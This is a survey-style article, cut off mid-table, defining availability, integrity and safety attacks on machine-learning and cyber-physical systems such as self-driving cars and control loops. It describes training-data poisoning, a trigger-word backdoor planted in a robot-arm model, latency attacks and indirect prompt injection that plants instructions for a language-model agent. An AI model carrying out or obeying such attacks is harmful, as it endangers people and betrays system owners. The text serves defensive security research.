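# Availability attacks versus integrity and safety attacks on machine-learning and cyber-physical systems: definitions and threat models

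## Background: security, safety and the control loop

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, a robot or a chemical plant, uses computers to sense and control a physical process. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2019) traces the term to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, who coined it in 2006 for a research programme that treated water, transport and energy as one engineering problem. An attacker can make such a system do something dangerous, which security researchers usually call a loss of integrity, or make it stop, stall or respond too late, which they usually call a loss of availability. Both terms come from data security and fit moving machines imperfectly, because a car that brakes late can injure a pedestrian as badly as a car that never detects one.

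### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security aims to preserve three properties. Confidentiality means that data stay hidden from unauthorized people. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered data, commands or model outputs. Availability means that a service works when someone needs it. In a car, confidentiality keeps the log of past journeys private, integrity protects the map's speed limits from improper changes, and availability means that the map loads before the car reaches the next junction.

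Teixeira, Pérez and colleagues (2012), in *Attack Models and Scenarios for Networked Control Systems*, define availability as "timely access" to data or functions. An office document that opens two seconds late is still available, but a controller needs each result by a deadline, and a brake command that arrives too late may be useless. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, therefore describe real-time availability as a stricter demand than most ordinary computer systems face. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook for computers that run physical equipment, reflects this by putting integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, and it treats safety as the overarching concern.

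### What dependability engineers mean

Dependability engineers began with breakdowns and came to attackers later, and their vocabulary is finer for it. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, joined that vocabulary to the language of security. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, and they divide it into five attributes:

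- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

Availability and reliability are easy to confuse. A car computer that restarts for one second in every hour is ready 99.97 per cent of the time, so its availability is high. Its reliability is poor, because it never runs for a full hour without restarting. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the car is during that second.

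Safety concerns consequences, while the other four attributes describe the system or its service. One event can therefore count against both availability and safety. If a brake computer freezes at a crossing and causes a collision, the freeze is a loss of availability and the collision is a safety failure. The two attributes can also conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues note. For example, a car with a flat battery in a locked garage is safe but unavailable.

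The same taxonomy distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a defect in the system's state, and a failure is the event in which the service departs from what it should be. The taxonomy treats an attack as a malicious external fault. An attack usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. When one component fails, its failure acts as a fault on the next component that relies on it, so a mistake in the camera software can eventually affect the brakes.

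A service can fail by delivering the wrong content, by delivering content too early or too late, or by halting. Avižienis and colleagues list three aims for an attacker: to disrupt or halt service, to obtain confidential information, and to modify the system improperly. These correspond to the security properties of availability, confidentiality and integrity, respectively. The list does not include causing a collision, though an attacker could cause one by modifying the system or by disrupting it.

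### Harm and adversaries

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. As summarised in *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 explains "unacceptable" by comparing risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity, with what society currently tolerates. Security is protection against an adversary.

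Many engineers distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, assign accidents and design flaws to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and they illustrate the split with a message sent over a noisy line. To protect the message's integrity against random corruption, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message, and the receiver repeats the computation to detect errors. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so protecting its integrity against attack requires a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the message.

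Industrial plants have the same gap. Cardenas points out that safety systems, fault detection and similar protections generally assume that failures are independent and non-malicious. Engineers design power grids to keep running after the loss of any single generator, line or substation, assuming that the protective equipment will react as configured. If an attacker changes that configuration first, the loss of one component can cause others to fail.

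Intent works less well as a definition of safety, because a strict reading would exclude any crash that somebody caused on purpose. Lin and colleagues do not apply it that strictly. In their example, an attacker who hijacks a car commits a security breach that causes a safety failure. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) found in *The SEMA referential framework* that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably by context, which causes trouble when several engineering disciplines have to protect the same infrastructure.

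For a machine that moves, it is clearer to use "safety" when referring to harm and "security" when referring to an opponent. A safety attack is then one intended to cause unsafe physical behaviour, whichever security property the attacker violates to cause it. Singhal, writing about the safety policies of AI developers, adds that safety and security differ in scope. Safety covers the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable mistakes. Security enforces a policy that the system's owner wrote, often for a single component, so a car with a secure camera can still be unsafe because its brakes are weak.

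### The control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure a physical process, called the plant. A controller compares the measurements with a target and computes commands, which actuators such as valves, motors or brakes carry out. The sensors then measure the resulting change, and the cycle repeats. For example, when a sensor in a water tank measures a low level, the controller opens the inlet valve further. Cárdenas and colleagues say the goal for such a tank is to keep the level x within bounds, x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max, even during an attack. Those bounds define the safe set, the range of physical states within which a system must stay. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, so a delay that ruins one process may have no noticeable effect on another.

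Because of the feedback, a bad signal in one part of the loop affects the other parts. Cardenas marks points all around the loop where an attacker could inject a false signal, or delay or block a true one and leave the controller working from stale data. A missing signal can also have the effect of a false one without any attacker. Cárdenas and colleagues describe a March 2008 incident at a nuclear power plant in which a monitoring computer restarted after a software update and reset data on the control system. The safety systems treated the lack of data as a drop in the cooling water, and the plant shut down.

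An automated vehicle is a control loop. The car on its road is the plant, cameras and laser scanners are the sensors, and the steering, motor and brakes are the actuators. The controller is software that works in four stages. Perception finds objects in each image or scan. Tracking links those detections over time to estimate each object's speed and direction. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, motor and braking commands.

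Planning is itself divided into stages. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a route planner that selects roads from the map, a behavioural planner that makes high-level choices such as cruising, stopping or changing lane, and a local planner that computes the exact trajectory. Each stage needs the output of the one before it, so a delay in one stage also delays the later ones. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a late detection delays planning and then control. Whether the delay matters depends on the slack, which is the spare time before the deadline.

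### One car on a narrow road

Suppose an automated car enters a narrow single-lane road. Cardboard boxes lie on the verge, and further along a pedestrian is about to cross. An attacker might want any of three outcomes.

An attacker could make a self-driving car hit a pedestrian by corrupting the perception system's output. If the pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects or appears in the wrong place, the planner keeps the car moving. This attack seems to violate integrity because the control loop is running on false data.

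The car could also stop when its lane is empty. Wan and colleagues found this flaw in Apollo, an open-source driving system. Version 5.0 kept a fixed buffer of 0.4 metres from every static obstacle, including those wholly outside the lane. Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres, in which case objects just beyond both edges leave a calculated width of 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres, less than Apollo's default car width of 2.11 metres. The planner then classifies the road as blocked, and the car stays where it is. Wan and colleagues call this a semantic denial of service, in which the attacker presents a situation that a working system interprets as a reason to stop or give up its task. The passengers have lost the service, so the attack seems to violate availability.

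The car could also brake too late. Perception detects the pedestrian and the planner selects the right manoeuvre, but the attacker has made the software do extra computation, which delays the brake command until it is no longer useful. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car travels more than eight metres during each second of delay. This is a latency attack. Gu and colleagues stress that it may leave the model's prediction unchanged, so a monitor that checks only whether predictions are correct can miss it. The failure again points to availability, because correct service was not ready by its deadline.

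The pedestrian, however, suffers the same injury as in the collision caused by false data. Gu and colleagues argue that a vehicle that perceives a pedestrian one second late may effectively not have perceived the pedestrian in time to act, depending on how far ahead it plans and what it does when results are missing. Experiments in simulation support this. *SlowTrack* (2023) presents an "availability-based" attack on object detection and tracking, and reports a vehicle crash rate of 95 per cent. In *SlowPerception* (2024), the added delay kept a simulated car from braking or changing lanes in time, so it hit the vehicle in front. Across that scenario and another with a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of cases on average. In the same comparison, SlowTrack had a success rate of zero, so neither percentage can safely be applied to a different set-up. In both experiments, though,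 a loss of availability led to a safety failure, which makes the two kinds of attack harder to distinguish. Machine-learning researchers also disagree on what counts as an availability attack.

### The four parts of a threat model

How seriously to take any of these outcomes depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions. The goal is the result the attacker wants, such as a collision, a needless stop or a late answer. Knowledge of the system can range from nothing to the full source code. Access means the places the attacker can reach, such as a sensor, a network link or only the roadside. The permitted actions are what the attacker may do there, within limits such as what is physically possible.

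Teixeira and colleagues distinguish between access that lets an attacker read signals and access that lets an attacker disturb them. An eavesdropper on a plant's network can learn a great deal without affecting the physical process, but may use that knowledge to prepare a later attack.

The narrow-road example depends on the limits on the attacker. Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot tamper with the inside of the car and can only add ordinary objects and road users to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles or another vehicle that obeys the traffic rules. Their tool for finding flaws uses the planner's source code because they built it for developers. The needless stops they look for can happen by accident, so they are also a robustness problem. They become a security problem when someone can trigger them at will and choose where, such as outside a fire station. The researchers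 exclude putting an obstacle directly in the car's path, since a car that stops for a box in front of it is working correctly.

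## What counts as an availability or an integrity attack on a machine-learning model

Over twenty years, researchers who study attacks on machine learning have defined "integrity" and "availability" in several ways. The earliest definitions cover attacks on filters that sort messages or network traffic into harmful and harmless. Later definitions differ from these and from one another.

### Two kinds of error in a filter

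*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of an intrusion detection system, which is software that labels each event on a network as normal or as an intrusion. The paper defines an integrity attack as one that produces false negatives, which are intrusions labeled as normal. It describes availability attacks as a broader class that cause so many errors, both false negatives and false positives (normal events labeled as intrusions), that the system becomes effectively unusable. For example, an administrator who faces constant false alarms may switch the detector off.

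Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, tied each type of attack to a security goal. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, and false negatives defeat it by letting a virus or an intruder through. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, and false positives defeat it by turning away legitimate traffic. They now defined an availability attack as one that causes denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeated the 2006 definition, which covers errors of both kinds, but their explanation of it mentions only harmless input that the filter wrongly blocks, as in 2010. They also added privacy violations, in which an attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information.

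The two definitions lead to different classifications of an attack that makes a spam filter pass every message. All the errors are false negatives, so the attack violates integrity under the 2010 definition. But the filter is also useless, which sounds like a loss of availability under the 2006 wording.

All three papers also classify attacks along two further axes, influence and specificity. On the influence axis, a causative attack tampers with the training data to change what the model learns, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and may, for example, probe the finished model for mistakes. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on a single input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Together the three axes give eight classes of attack, which Barreno and colleagues illustrated with a spam filter. A spammer who disguises a message to get it past the filter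 carries out an exploratory integrity attack. The attack is causative if the spammer instead sends innocent-looking messages in advance to teach the filter to accept the vocabulary of a coming campaign. A causative availability attack trains the filter to block legitimate email, either one particular message or normal email in general.

The same research group tried causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. After training on attack messages full of ordinary words, the filter began to block legitimate email. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues report that control of 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

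Huang and colleagues give two reasons why somebody might make a spam filter block legitimate email. An unscrupulous business owner might want a competitor's email orders to disappear. A spammer might want the user to lose patience and disable the filter, letting all the spam through. Both attackers cause false positives, but the spammer does it to get past the filter, which is what an integrity attack normally achieves.

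An integrity attack on a model can also be meant to deny users a network service. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that learned what normal traffic on a large network looked like. By adding traffic during training, an attacker could make the detector miss a later denial-of-service attack. They class this tampering as an integrity attack because it raises the detector's false-negative rate.

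### Poisoning and overall accuracy

Tampering with training data is now usually called poisoning. It is a realistic threat because an attacker who cannot edit an existing training database may still be able to add new data to it, as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out.

Work on poisoning has changed how availability and integrity attacks are defined. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe availability poisoning as an attack that degrades a model on all inputs. They count two narrower attacks as integrity violations. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. These definitions distinguish availability from integrity by the number of inputs affected,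 which Barreno and colleagues had put on a separate axis. The two schemes therefore differ on a version of the SpamBayes attack that blocks one particular email. Huang and colleagues call it a targeted availability attack, but under the NIST definitions it is targeted poisoning, and therefore an integrity violation.

Different researchers have classified the same attack as an availability attack and as an integrity attack. Polygraph generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and Perdisci and colleagues showed that misleading traffic could stop it from learning useful ones. Vassilev and colleagues list this among the first availability attacks because it degraded the whole model enough to prevent its use. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) discuss it under the heading "Targeting Integrity" in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning.

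The same problem arises in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent data because the plant's signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack later. Vassilev and colleagues class this as availability poisoning, but a missed attack is a false negative, so Barreno and colleagues would have called it an integrity attack.

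How much data must an attacker control to lower accuracy across the board? Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and a co-author about an adversary who can corrupt a fraction β of the training examples. No learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε or less unless

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε).

For 90 per cent accuracy, ε is 0.1, so β can be at most 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent. The theorem limits what the best possible algorithm can withstand, but a particular algorithm may fail with much less poison, as SpamBayes did at 1 per cent. A crude attack may need far more. In experiments with two-class models, Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40 per cent of the training labels at random to degrade performance, or about 30 per cent when they started with the examples that the model classified most confidently.

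Vassilev and colleagues say that availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, so developers can usually detect it by monitoring standard performance measures, but would rather prevent it during training than discover it in a finished model.

Data owners can use availability poisoning to protect themselves. Before publishing a photograph, its owner makes small, barely noticeable changes that cause a model trained on many such pictures to perform badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. Publishing them counts as an availability attack because it reduces the model's accuracy in general, but "availability" here means something very different from "timely access". The owner withholds only the pictures' usefulness for training. Anyone can still view the photographs, and the trained model still returns predictions promptly.

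The "attacker" in this case is the person with a right to the data, and the "victim" is whoever copied it. Barreno and colleagues suggested a similar reversal in 2006, in which a defender might feed false information to an adversary trying to work out how a filter makes its decisions. The adversary would then be in much the same position as a learner under an indiscriminate causative availability attack.

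### Late answers and the NIST taxonomy

A latency attack, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack, can delay a model's answer without making it wrong, so a definition based on false positives and false negatives doesn't cover it. Papernot and colleagues already covered such attacks in 2016 by counting reduced speed and blocked access, along with reduced quality, as goals of availability attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks under availability and note that the attacker only needs to be able to query the model.

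The NIST definitions are broad enough to cover both slow models and inaccurate ones. An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that disrupts other people's or programs' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that serve the adversary's objective. Neither definition mentions types of error, so both can apply to a model that outputs a steering angle instead of yes or no.

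These broad definitions overlap. An attacker who wants to stop a service might do so by making the model give a wrong answer. This is an integrity attack because the wrong answer aligns with the attacker's objective, and also an availability attack because users lose reliable access. Vassilev and colleagues draw availability, integrity and privacy as three separate circles, but list some techniques, such as model poisoning, in more than one.

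Vassilev and colleagues treat generative models, which produce text, images and other content, in a separate taxonomy. This taxonomy keeps the same three categories and adds a fourth, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the model, such as those meant to prevent harmful output. They list misuse enablement separately as a goal especially relevant to generative models, although one could call it an integrity violation because the output serves the attacker against the owner's wishes.

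Availability and integrity attacks overlap most clearly in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads. The instructions might make the model carry out a long task before it answers, or tell it not to use its search tool. Vassilev and colleagues class both as availability attacks because the user gets a late answer or loses a function. But the model is also following the attacker's instructions, which is how they describe an integrity attack on an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks).

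NIST is revising the taxonomy. It released a public draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest finished version. The draft's abstract again arranges attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but refers to "SI systems" instead of "AI systems". In the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) expands "SI" as "Super Intelligence" and says the new edition concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately.

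### One false alarm with two labels

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's right and wrong answers by type. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector makes 1,000 checks, and a pedestrian is in the car's path in 50 of them. The table gives invented results for normal operation, an attack that hides pedestrians, and an attack that makes an empty road look occupied.

| Result | Normal operation | Hidden pedestrians | Phantom pedestrians |
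|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present and detected (true positive) | 49 | 39 | 49 |
| Pedestrian present but missed (false negative) | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Road clear but detector raises an alarm (false positive) | 5 | 5 | 195 |
| Road clear and no alarm (true negative) | 945 | 945 | 755 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.4% | 80.4% |

Hiding pedestrians lowers the detector's accuracy by only one percentage point but raises the share of pedestrians it misses from 2 to 22 per cent. Adding phantom pedestrians lowers accuracy much more, but the detector misses no more real pedestrians than before. If the car stops at every alarm, 195 of its 244 stops (80 per cent) are needless.

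In one of the attacker's false alarms, the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road and the car stops. The detector's output is false in a way the attacker chose, so the attacker has violated its integrity as Papernot and colleagues and NIST define it. The car is also no longer transporting its passengers, so the attacker has violated availability under the 2010 definition of Barreno and colleagues. Both labels are correct because integrity here describes the model's output, while availability describes the service the vehicle provides.

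Papernot and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They argue that integrity makes sense both for a model and for the system around it, but that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation". Their example is an attack on a car's vision system that forces the car to stop at once, blocking traffic on a highway. The people who lose a service include drivers who have no connection with the model. The argument also applies to latency attacks. Anyone can time a model on its own, but whether its answer is late depends on a deadline set by the surrounding system.

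The 2006 definition also requires "so many" errors that the system becomes unusable, but it gives no threshold. Five needless stops in 1,000 checks may be tolerable, but 195 surely are not. Where a vehicle stops can matter more than how often, since one stop outside a fire station may do more damage than dozens on quiet streets.

Another weakness of definitions based on false positives is that the names depend on what the designer counts as a positive answer. Barreno and colleagues use "positive" for hostile input. If an engineer instead built the car's detector to report a clear road, a phantom pedestrian would be a false negative, and the attack would change from an availability attack to an integrity attack even though the car behaved the same way. False positives deny service only where a positive answer blocks or stops something. In face recognition, a positive answer means that the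 face matches, so a false positive can let an impostor in, and Papernot and colleagues therefore treat attacks that cause false positives as attacks on integrity.

### A robot arm that abandons its task

An experiment by Bühler and Schutera (2026), reported in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, is harder to classify. They trained smolVLA, a vision-language-action model, to make a small robot arm pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs positions for the robot's joints.

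Bühler and Schutera trained one version of the model on 320 clean demonstrations of the task, another with one poisoned demonstration added, and another with three added. Each poisoned demonstration paired an instruction containing a trigger word with a single fixed arm position, instead of the movements the task requires. They gave each version 30 attempts with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word somewhere in the instruction. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

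With ordinary instructions, all three versions succeeded about half the time. With the trigger word, the success rates were as follows:

| Poisoned demonstrations | Success rate with the trigger word | Successful attempts out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 25 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0 |

Even the clean model's score fell, from 50 per cent to 27.8 per cent, when the instruction contained the unfamiliar word. The three poisoned demonstrations therefore account only for the further fall from 27.8 per cent to zero, which is still a large effect for about 1 per cent of the training data.

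The two poisoned versions also failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera scored from 0 to 1 how closely each model's predicted movements matched recorded demonstrations. With one poisoned demonstration, the score stayed at 0.94 when the trigger word was present, so the arm still moved plausibly but usually failed to finish the task. With three poisoned demonstrations, the score dropped to 0.17, and the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there.

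Under the 2006 and 2010 definitions, the backdoor is a causative attack, but it can't be classified as an integrity or availability attack because a set of joint positions is neither a false positive nor a false negative. Under the poisoning definitions it is an integrity attack, since the model performs normally until it meets the trigger. The NIST index also lists backdoors under integrity and not under availability. Yet NIST's general definition of an availability breakdown fits too, because a user whose instruction contains the trigger word does not get reliable service, and Bühler and Schutera call the result a denial of service.

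The label matters in practice because a developer who hears "denial of service" might watch the robot's overall success rate. That check usually exposes availability poisoning, but here the rate would stay at its usual 50 per cent until somebody used the trigger word. Bühler and Schutera recommend considering where training data come from, especially on platforms where anyone can contribute demonstrations. One such collection held about 22,900 demonstrations, and they calculate that 1 per cent of it would be roughly 230. Their experiment covered only one arm, one task and one trigger word, and nobody has yet shown that the attack works at the scale of that collection.

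The arm moved to a position that the attacker had chosen, whatever the cameras showed, rather than simply stopping. That is harmless on a laboratory bench with a Lego brick, but a similar movement by a heavy industrial arm beside a worker might not be. The definitions so far do not distinguish between these cases.

### Property violated and physical outcome

It helps to ask two separate questions about an attack. One is which security property the attacker violated in the output of a component, such as a detector or a planner. The other is what the machine then did. The answers form a grid:

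| Property violated | Someone is endangered | Service is lost but nobody is endangered | No physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the output is wrong | The detector misses a pedestrian and the car drives on | A phantom pedestrian stops the car on an empty side street; the trigger word sends the arm to its fixed position on the bench | The detector reports a phantom pedestrian while the car is parked |
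| Availability: the output is late or missing | The brake command arrives too late to prevent a collision | The camera software freezes and the car pulls over safely | The camera software freezes while the car is parked |

The grid resolves the conflict over the false alarm. The alarm goes in the integrity row because the detector's output is wrong, and in the lost-service column because the passengers lose their journey. The grid also covers semantic denial of service, such as the roadside boxes that made Apollo's planner treat a passable road as blocked. The boxes were real and the planner produced its output on time, but the output was wrong, so the case belongs in the integrity row even though the result was a loss of service.

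Safety attacks aim at the "endangered" column and can come from either row. The same act can also move between columns when the surroundings change. If the phantom pedestrian appears on a motorway instead of a side street, the detector makes the same error and the car stops in the same way, but the driver behind may now be in danger.

That is the main reason not to treat safety as a fourth security property beside confidentiality, integrity and availability. An engineer can test the integrity of a detector's output by comparing it with what was on the road, and its availability by checking whether it arrived by the deadline. Neither test shows whether anybody was at risk, because that also depends on the car's speed, the state of its brakes and who was nearby.

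NIST has added a fourth category, misuse, but this is not a precedent for adding safety. Vassilev and colleagues define misuse by the restriction that the attacker gets around, not by the harm that follows. The restriction is part of the system, so a defender can find it and strengthen it. An attacker who wants a collision still has to cause it by some means, such as a false output, a late one or a restriction that fails to hold. If safety were a fourth property, the missed pedestrian would count twice, under both integrity and safety, and the safety entry would not help an engineer decide whether to check the data or the deadline.

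## Availability in a control loop: missing signals and false signals

Testing an output against a deadline is stricter than the usual measure of availability, which is the share of time for which a service works. Engineers calculate that share as

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF, the mean time to failure, is the average length of a working spell, and MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average length of an outage. A service with 99.9 per cent availability is down for 0.1 per cent of the year, or 8.76 hours. That could be one outage of 8.76 hours. It could also be 31,536 outages of one second each, roughly one every 17 minutes, and the percentage would be the same.

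A long outage would probably be worse for an office than a short one, but a short outage may crash a drone that has to correct its balance many times a second.

The percentage also leaves out when the outages happen, which an attacker can choose. *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2015) points out that most research on control over unreliable networks assumes that messages go missing according to some probability distribution, which an attacker has no reason to follow.

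### Maximum waiting time

Virgil Gligor's *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) offered an alternative to percentages by giving a general definition of denial of service for operating systems. It traced all cases to one user's progress depending on what another user does. *Availability Policies*, a set of slides for the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, defines denial of service as one group of users making a service unavailable to another group for longer than a defined maximum waiting time.

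This definition distinguishes between the two services, which the percentage could not do. If the maximum waiting time is half a second, every one-second outage is a denial of service, and so is the 8.76-hour outage. If the maximum is one hour, only the 8.76-hour outage is.

*A resource allocation model for denial of service* (Millen, 1992) distinguishes policies that set a maximum waiting time from policies that require only a finite one, so that every request succeeds eventually. It also suggests probabilistic policies, which allow some uncertainty about the wait.

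The difference between "eventually" and "within half a second" corresponds to the distinction in computer science between liveness and safety properties. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as a brake command reaching the brakes. A safety property requires that something bad never happen, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track at once. "Safety" is a term of logic here and need not involve harm, so a rule that a log file never exceeds one gigabyte is also a safety property.

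An observer can see a safety property being violated, for example when two trains are on one stretch of track. A violation of a liveness property can't be observed, because a missing brake command might still arrive later. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. If every brake command must arrive within 100 milliseconds, a monitor can detect when one is late. Cárdenas and colleagues list both liveness and safety among the possible operational goals of a control system, along with stability and good performance.

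### Equations for a missing signal and a false one

The right deadline depends on how fast the physical process changes, so control engineers begin with a model of the process. Cárdenas and colleagues use a linear model in which time advances in steps numbered k:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k

y_k = C x_k

The state x_k is a list of numbers that describes the process at step k, such as the water levels in several tanks. The controller's commands are u_k and the sensor measurements are y_k. Matrix A describes how the state would change without commands or noise, B describes the effect of the commands, and C describes how the measurements depend on the state. The noise w_k represents disturbances and errors in the model.

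An attack adds one term to each equation:

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k + Γ r_k

y_k = C x_k + Ψ z_k

Cárdenas and colleagues set Γ = B for an attack on commands and Ψ = C for an attack on measurements. The kind of attack then depends on the r and z the attacker chooses once the attack begins.

| Signal under attack | Denial of service | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Command i | r_i = −u_i, so the actuator receives 0 | r_i = −u_i + α_i, so the actuator receives α_i |
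| Measurement i | z_i = −x_i, so the controller receives 0 | z_i = −x_i + β_i, so the controller receives β_i |

In both columns the attacker first cancels the true signal. In a deception attack, the attacker then adds a false value, α or β. If that value is zero, the two columns are identical, so in this model a missing signal is a false signal of zero, and the physical process responds to both in the same way. The two still differ for the defender, because a message authentication code can expose a forged command but can't restore a blocked one.

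*An Overview on Denial-of-Service Attacks in Control Systems* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2019) describes two ways to handle a control message that fails to arrive. Many designs apply zero input, while others hold the last command received. Neither is safer in general. Zero input is a sensible default for a heater but a bad one for a cooling pump. Holding the last steering command works for a car on a straight road but not for one just coming out of a bend.

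Cárdenas and colleagues define security by what happens to the physical state, without mentioning uptime. They imagine a (p,q)-adversary, who can choose any p channels between the controller and its sensors or actuators and block all of them for q units of time. Let P be the safe set. The system is (p,q,ε)-secure if, for every such adversary, the controller has a sequence of commands, based on the information available to it, for which

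Pr[x_k ∈ P] ≥ 1 − ε for every step k from 0 to N.

If p is 1, q is 10 and ε is 0.01, then for each single channel the adversary might block for ten steps, there must be a sequence of commands that keeps the water levels within bounds with at least 99 per cent probability at each step.

The formula gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to, because it applies to each step separately. If exits from the safe set at different steps were independent, a 1 per cent chance at each of 100 steps would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one exit. An operator whose tank must never overflow needs a limit on the probability for the whole run. Cárdenas and colleagues describe the problem this way in words before they write the formula. The definition covers only denial of service, although the same test would make sense for deception.

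### How much interruption a loop can tolerate

A (p,q)-adversary has a fixed allowance of q units of time. De Persis and Tesi consider attackers who can start and stop as often as they like, within two limits. For every interval from time τ to time t, the number of interruptions n and their total duration |Ξ| must satisfy

n(τ,t) ≤ η + (t − τ)/τ_D

|Ξ(τ,t)| ≤ κ + (t − τ)/T.

Over a long period, interruptions start no more than once every τ_D units of time on average, and they take up no more than 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow for short bursts above those averages. For example, with τ_D = 10 seconds, T = 5, η = 1 and κ = 2 seconds, any minute can contain at most 7 interruptions, lasting at most 14 seconds in total.

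Both limits are necessary. If only the total duration is limited, an attacker who knows the transmission times can block every message with extremely short pulses that add up to almost no time. A single interruption can last forever if only the number of interruptions is limited.

The limits must also hold over every interval, not just those that begin at the start of operation. Cetinkaya and colleagues explain that an attacker could otherwise stay quiet for a long time, then use the accumulated allowance for one very long attack. Without disturbances, a stable loop might survive this because the quiet period would have brought the state very close to its target. In practice, small disturbances keep pushing the state away, and a long interruption lets the deviation grow. If the duration limit applies to every interval, no single interruption can last longer than κT/(T − 1), which is 2.5 seconds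 with the numbers above.

De Persis and Tesi then prove that the loop remains stable if

Δ*/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

The condition compares recovery with deterioration using a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far the process is from its target. This number shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁ while signals get through and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ while they do not. If the loop is without fresh signals for a share s of the time, the number shrinks in the long run when ω₁(1 − s) > ω₂s, or equivalently when s < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

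The left-hand side is this share s. The term 1/T is the time taken up by the interruptions themselves. The term Δ*/τ_D accounts for the delay after an interruption ends, which the controller cannot detect, so it may wait up to Δ* before retrying. A controller that retries more often during an interruption can therefore tolerate more interruptions.

The guarantee can be very conservative. De Persis and Tesi applied it to a small system that is unstable without control, and it allowed interruptions for only about 3 per cent of the time. A different choice of K, the matrix that converts measurements into commands, raised the limit to about 10 per cent. With the second K, a simulated system remained stable even though random interruptions took up about 42 per cent of the time. De Persis and Tesi attribute part of the gap to the generality of their result, which has to cover the worst pattern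 of interruptions within the limits, whereas the simulation used a random one.

Stability is also a weaker guarantee than staying in the safe set. Here it means that the effect of the starting state dies away and that limited disturbances cause limited deviations, but those deviations may still be larger than the plant can tolerate. Cetinkaya and colleagues note that the burst constants η and κ do not affect whether a linear system is stable. The constants do, however, affect how far the state can stray.

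### Nine losses in a row

A system with a single number as its state shows the difference. Suppose that x is the distance from the target, that the safety limit is 5, and that x starts at 1. In each step without a signal x is multiplied by 1.2, and in each step with a signal it is multiplied by 0.5. Cetinkaya and colleagues give a stability condition for systems of this kind. If ρ is the long-run share of signals that fail to arrive, the state shrinks towards zero when

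(1 − ρ) ln 0.5 + ρ ln 1.2 < 0.

Solving for ρ gives ρ < 0.693/(0.693 + 0.182) ≈ 0.79. The loop stays stable even if it loses about 79 per cent of its signals, because one successful step undoes almost four failed ones.

But nine losses in a row multiply the state by 1.2⁹, or 5.16, which takes it from 1 to just past the limit. The table compares three ways of losing nine signals out of twelve.

| Order of events | Signals lost | Highest value of x | Value of x after 12 steps |
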